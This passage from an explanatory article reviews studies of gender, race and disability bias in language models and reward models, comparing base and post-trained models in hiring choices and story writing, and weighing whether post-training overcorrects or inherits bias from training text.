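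The positive words may also have little to do with merit. *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019) found that positive adjectives accompanying female nouns often described looks, such as "beautiful" and "pretty", while negative verbs accompanying male nouns often concerned violence, such as "murder" and "threaten". A model trained on such text might write more positively about women without favouring them for a job. Rozado adds that word lists label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although the first invites sympathy and the second criticism.

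### Models before and after post-training

A more direct test compares a base model with its post-trained version. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) did this with ten pairs of models. The study used CVs for 177 American occupations, each with a section stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, so a regression could estimate how much weight the model gave to each factor.

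The table shows how belonging to each group changed a candidate's odds of being chosen, calculated from the published changes.

| Candidate | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +3% | +13% |
| Black rather than white | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled rather than not | −3% | −8% |

The base models slightly favoured women, and post-training increased that advantage by 396 per cent. Across all 20 post-trained models in the study, being a woman helped about as much as having an extra year of education.

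Post-training also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications, by between 235 and 352 per cent, so the increase in the weight on gender is weaker evidence for overcorrection than it seems. Base models are trained to continue text, not to answer questions, and their choices were close to random, which makes any preference look small. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the weight on gender grew by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. Much of the increase could therefore come from models carrying out the task more consistently, with a preference they already had, though an employer would still see the full 13 per cent.

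Post-training increased the credit women received for the same skills, but it also added a penalty of about 6 per cent in the odds for women whose CVs showed no work experience.

#### One model at four stages

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines written text instead of choices. It uses a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. In post-training, the model learns first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for solving tasks that a program can check.

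At each stage, the model wrote stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women already had higher regard than those about men, by 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in sentiment was only 0.04 and could be due to chance. Post-training made the stories less positive about both sexes on both measures, but less so for women, which moved both gaps in their favour. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the fall in tone. Occupation mattered far more than gender. The gap in regard between teachers and mechanics was 2.15 standard deviations, more than ten times the gap between women and men.

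These results support both explanations, because the gap in regard existed before post-training and grew during it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how much expertise models expressed when prompts named a demographic group, and found a similar continuity. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged.

When the prompt did not state a gender, each training stage made OLMo 3 more likely to write about a woman. The odds were 2.31 times those of the base model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. In an occupation where the base model wrote about women half the time, the final model would do so about 76 per cent of the time. Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the example answers from the first stage. Female words were 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, but most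 mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. They concluded that neither pattern accounts for the change.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same developer's models, shows why comparisons between generations can mislead. It examined the first OLMo model and its training text, in which only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women appeared even less in the base model's output than in that text, but the fully post-trained version over-represented them in most occupations. Its preference training may have contributed to this change, because the answers it learned to prefer were less dominated by male words than the answers it learned to avoid.

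The OLMo 3 base model, by contrast, already overrepresented women relative to the American workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations. The two base models leaned in opposite directions before any post-training, although the studies used different prompts. A change between generations, such as the one Gao and colleagues found, could also begin in the training text. How often a model writes about women also does not show whether it favours them.

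### Reward models

In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between answers to score new ones. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If post-training overcorrects, reward models might be expected to give higher scores to text about women.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found no such shared preference in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They gave reward models 240 pairs of sentences about people at work. The sentences in each pair differed only in the pronoun's gender. Of 16 dedicated reward models, six tended to score the male version higher, four tended to score the female version higher, and six showed no clear difference. One model from Skywork scored the female version higher in only 27 per cent of pairs, while Eurus did so in 65 per cent. They suggest that such preferences are largely quirks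 of individual training runs.

In another test, reward models chose between a sentence that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Twelve of the 16 preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the opposite, which is not what we would expect from overcorrection. But these were openly available models scoring short sentences, and companies may use different ones for their own chatbots.

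Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, tested a newer Skywork reward model in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. The model scored the same reply to counterfactual pairs of prompts, one mentioning a man and the other a woman. It gave the reply a higher score under the male prompt 74 per cent of the time. Training with this model would not necessarily favour men, because the training method they studied compares replies only with other replies to the same prompt, so a bonus for every reply to a male prompt cancels out.

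The reward model also scored replies higher when they matched the gender in the prompt, a smaller effect that does not cancel out. Replies written for male prompts scored 0.379 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one, and replies written for female prompts scored 0.088 points higher under the female prompt. A language model trained on these scores would therefore learn to answer women and men differently.

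Demir and colleagues confirmed this by training a small model. They first taught it to answer questions using 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, then trained it to maximise the reward model's scores. Its answers became more helpful, but it treated demographic groups less equally. Post-training can create differences between groups even when it is meant only to improve helpfulness. The published results do not show whether women or men benefited. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a simpler test, which adds "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to identical replies and checks whether the scores change.

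### Race and disability

The training-text explanation works less well for race than for gender. Most of the embeddings Rozado tested placed first names popular among African Americans nearer to negative words. Wang and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and gave women 4 per cent more than men. A model that copied these patterns would slightly favour women and strongly favour white candidates.

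GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates in Gao and colleagues' test, but nine of the 13 later models in the race test favoured Black candidates and the other four showed no gap. In Wang and colleagues' matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413 per cent, almost the same as the increase for women. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen a preference for women that employers also show, but it moves models further from how employers treat Black candidates.

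The advantage for Black candidates is less consistent than the advantage for women, because most of the models An and colleagues tested scored Black men below white men. Wang and colleagues stated race explicitly instead of implying it through names, which may have made the models' responses more cautious about race.

Post-training does not help every disadvantaged group, since disabled candidates did worse after it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data may be responsible. In 110,295 safety examples used in OLMo 3's post-training, they found that text arguing for a group's equal standing was 34 per cent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent less common than for race. This fits the idea that a model learns to favour the groups such text defends, but three groups and one set of training data are too few to establish it. A model might also treat a disability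 as relevant to whether someone can do a job. Researchers could test the idea by training the same base model with and without these examples and comparing the two versions' choices, but none of these studies did so.
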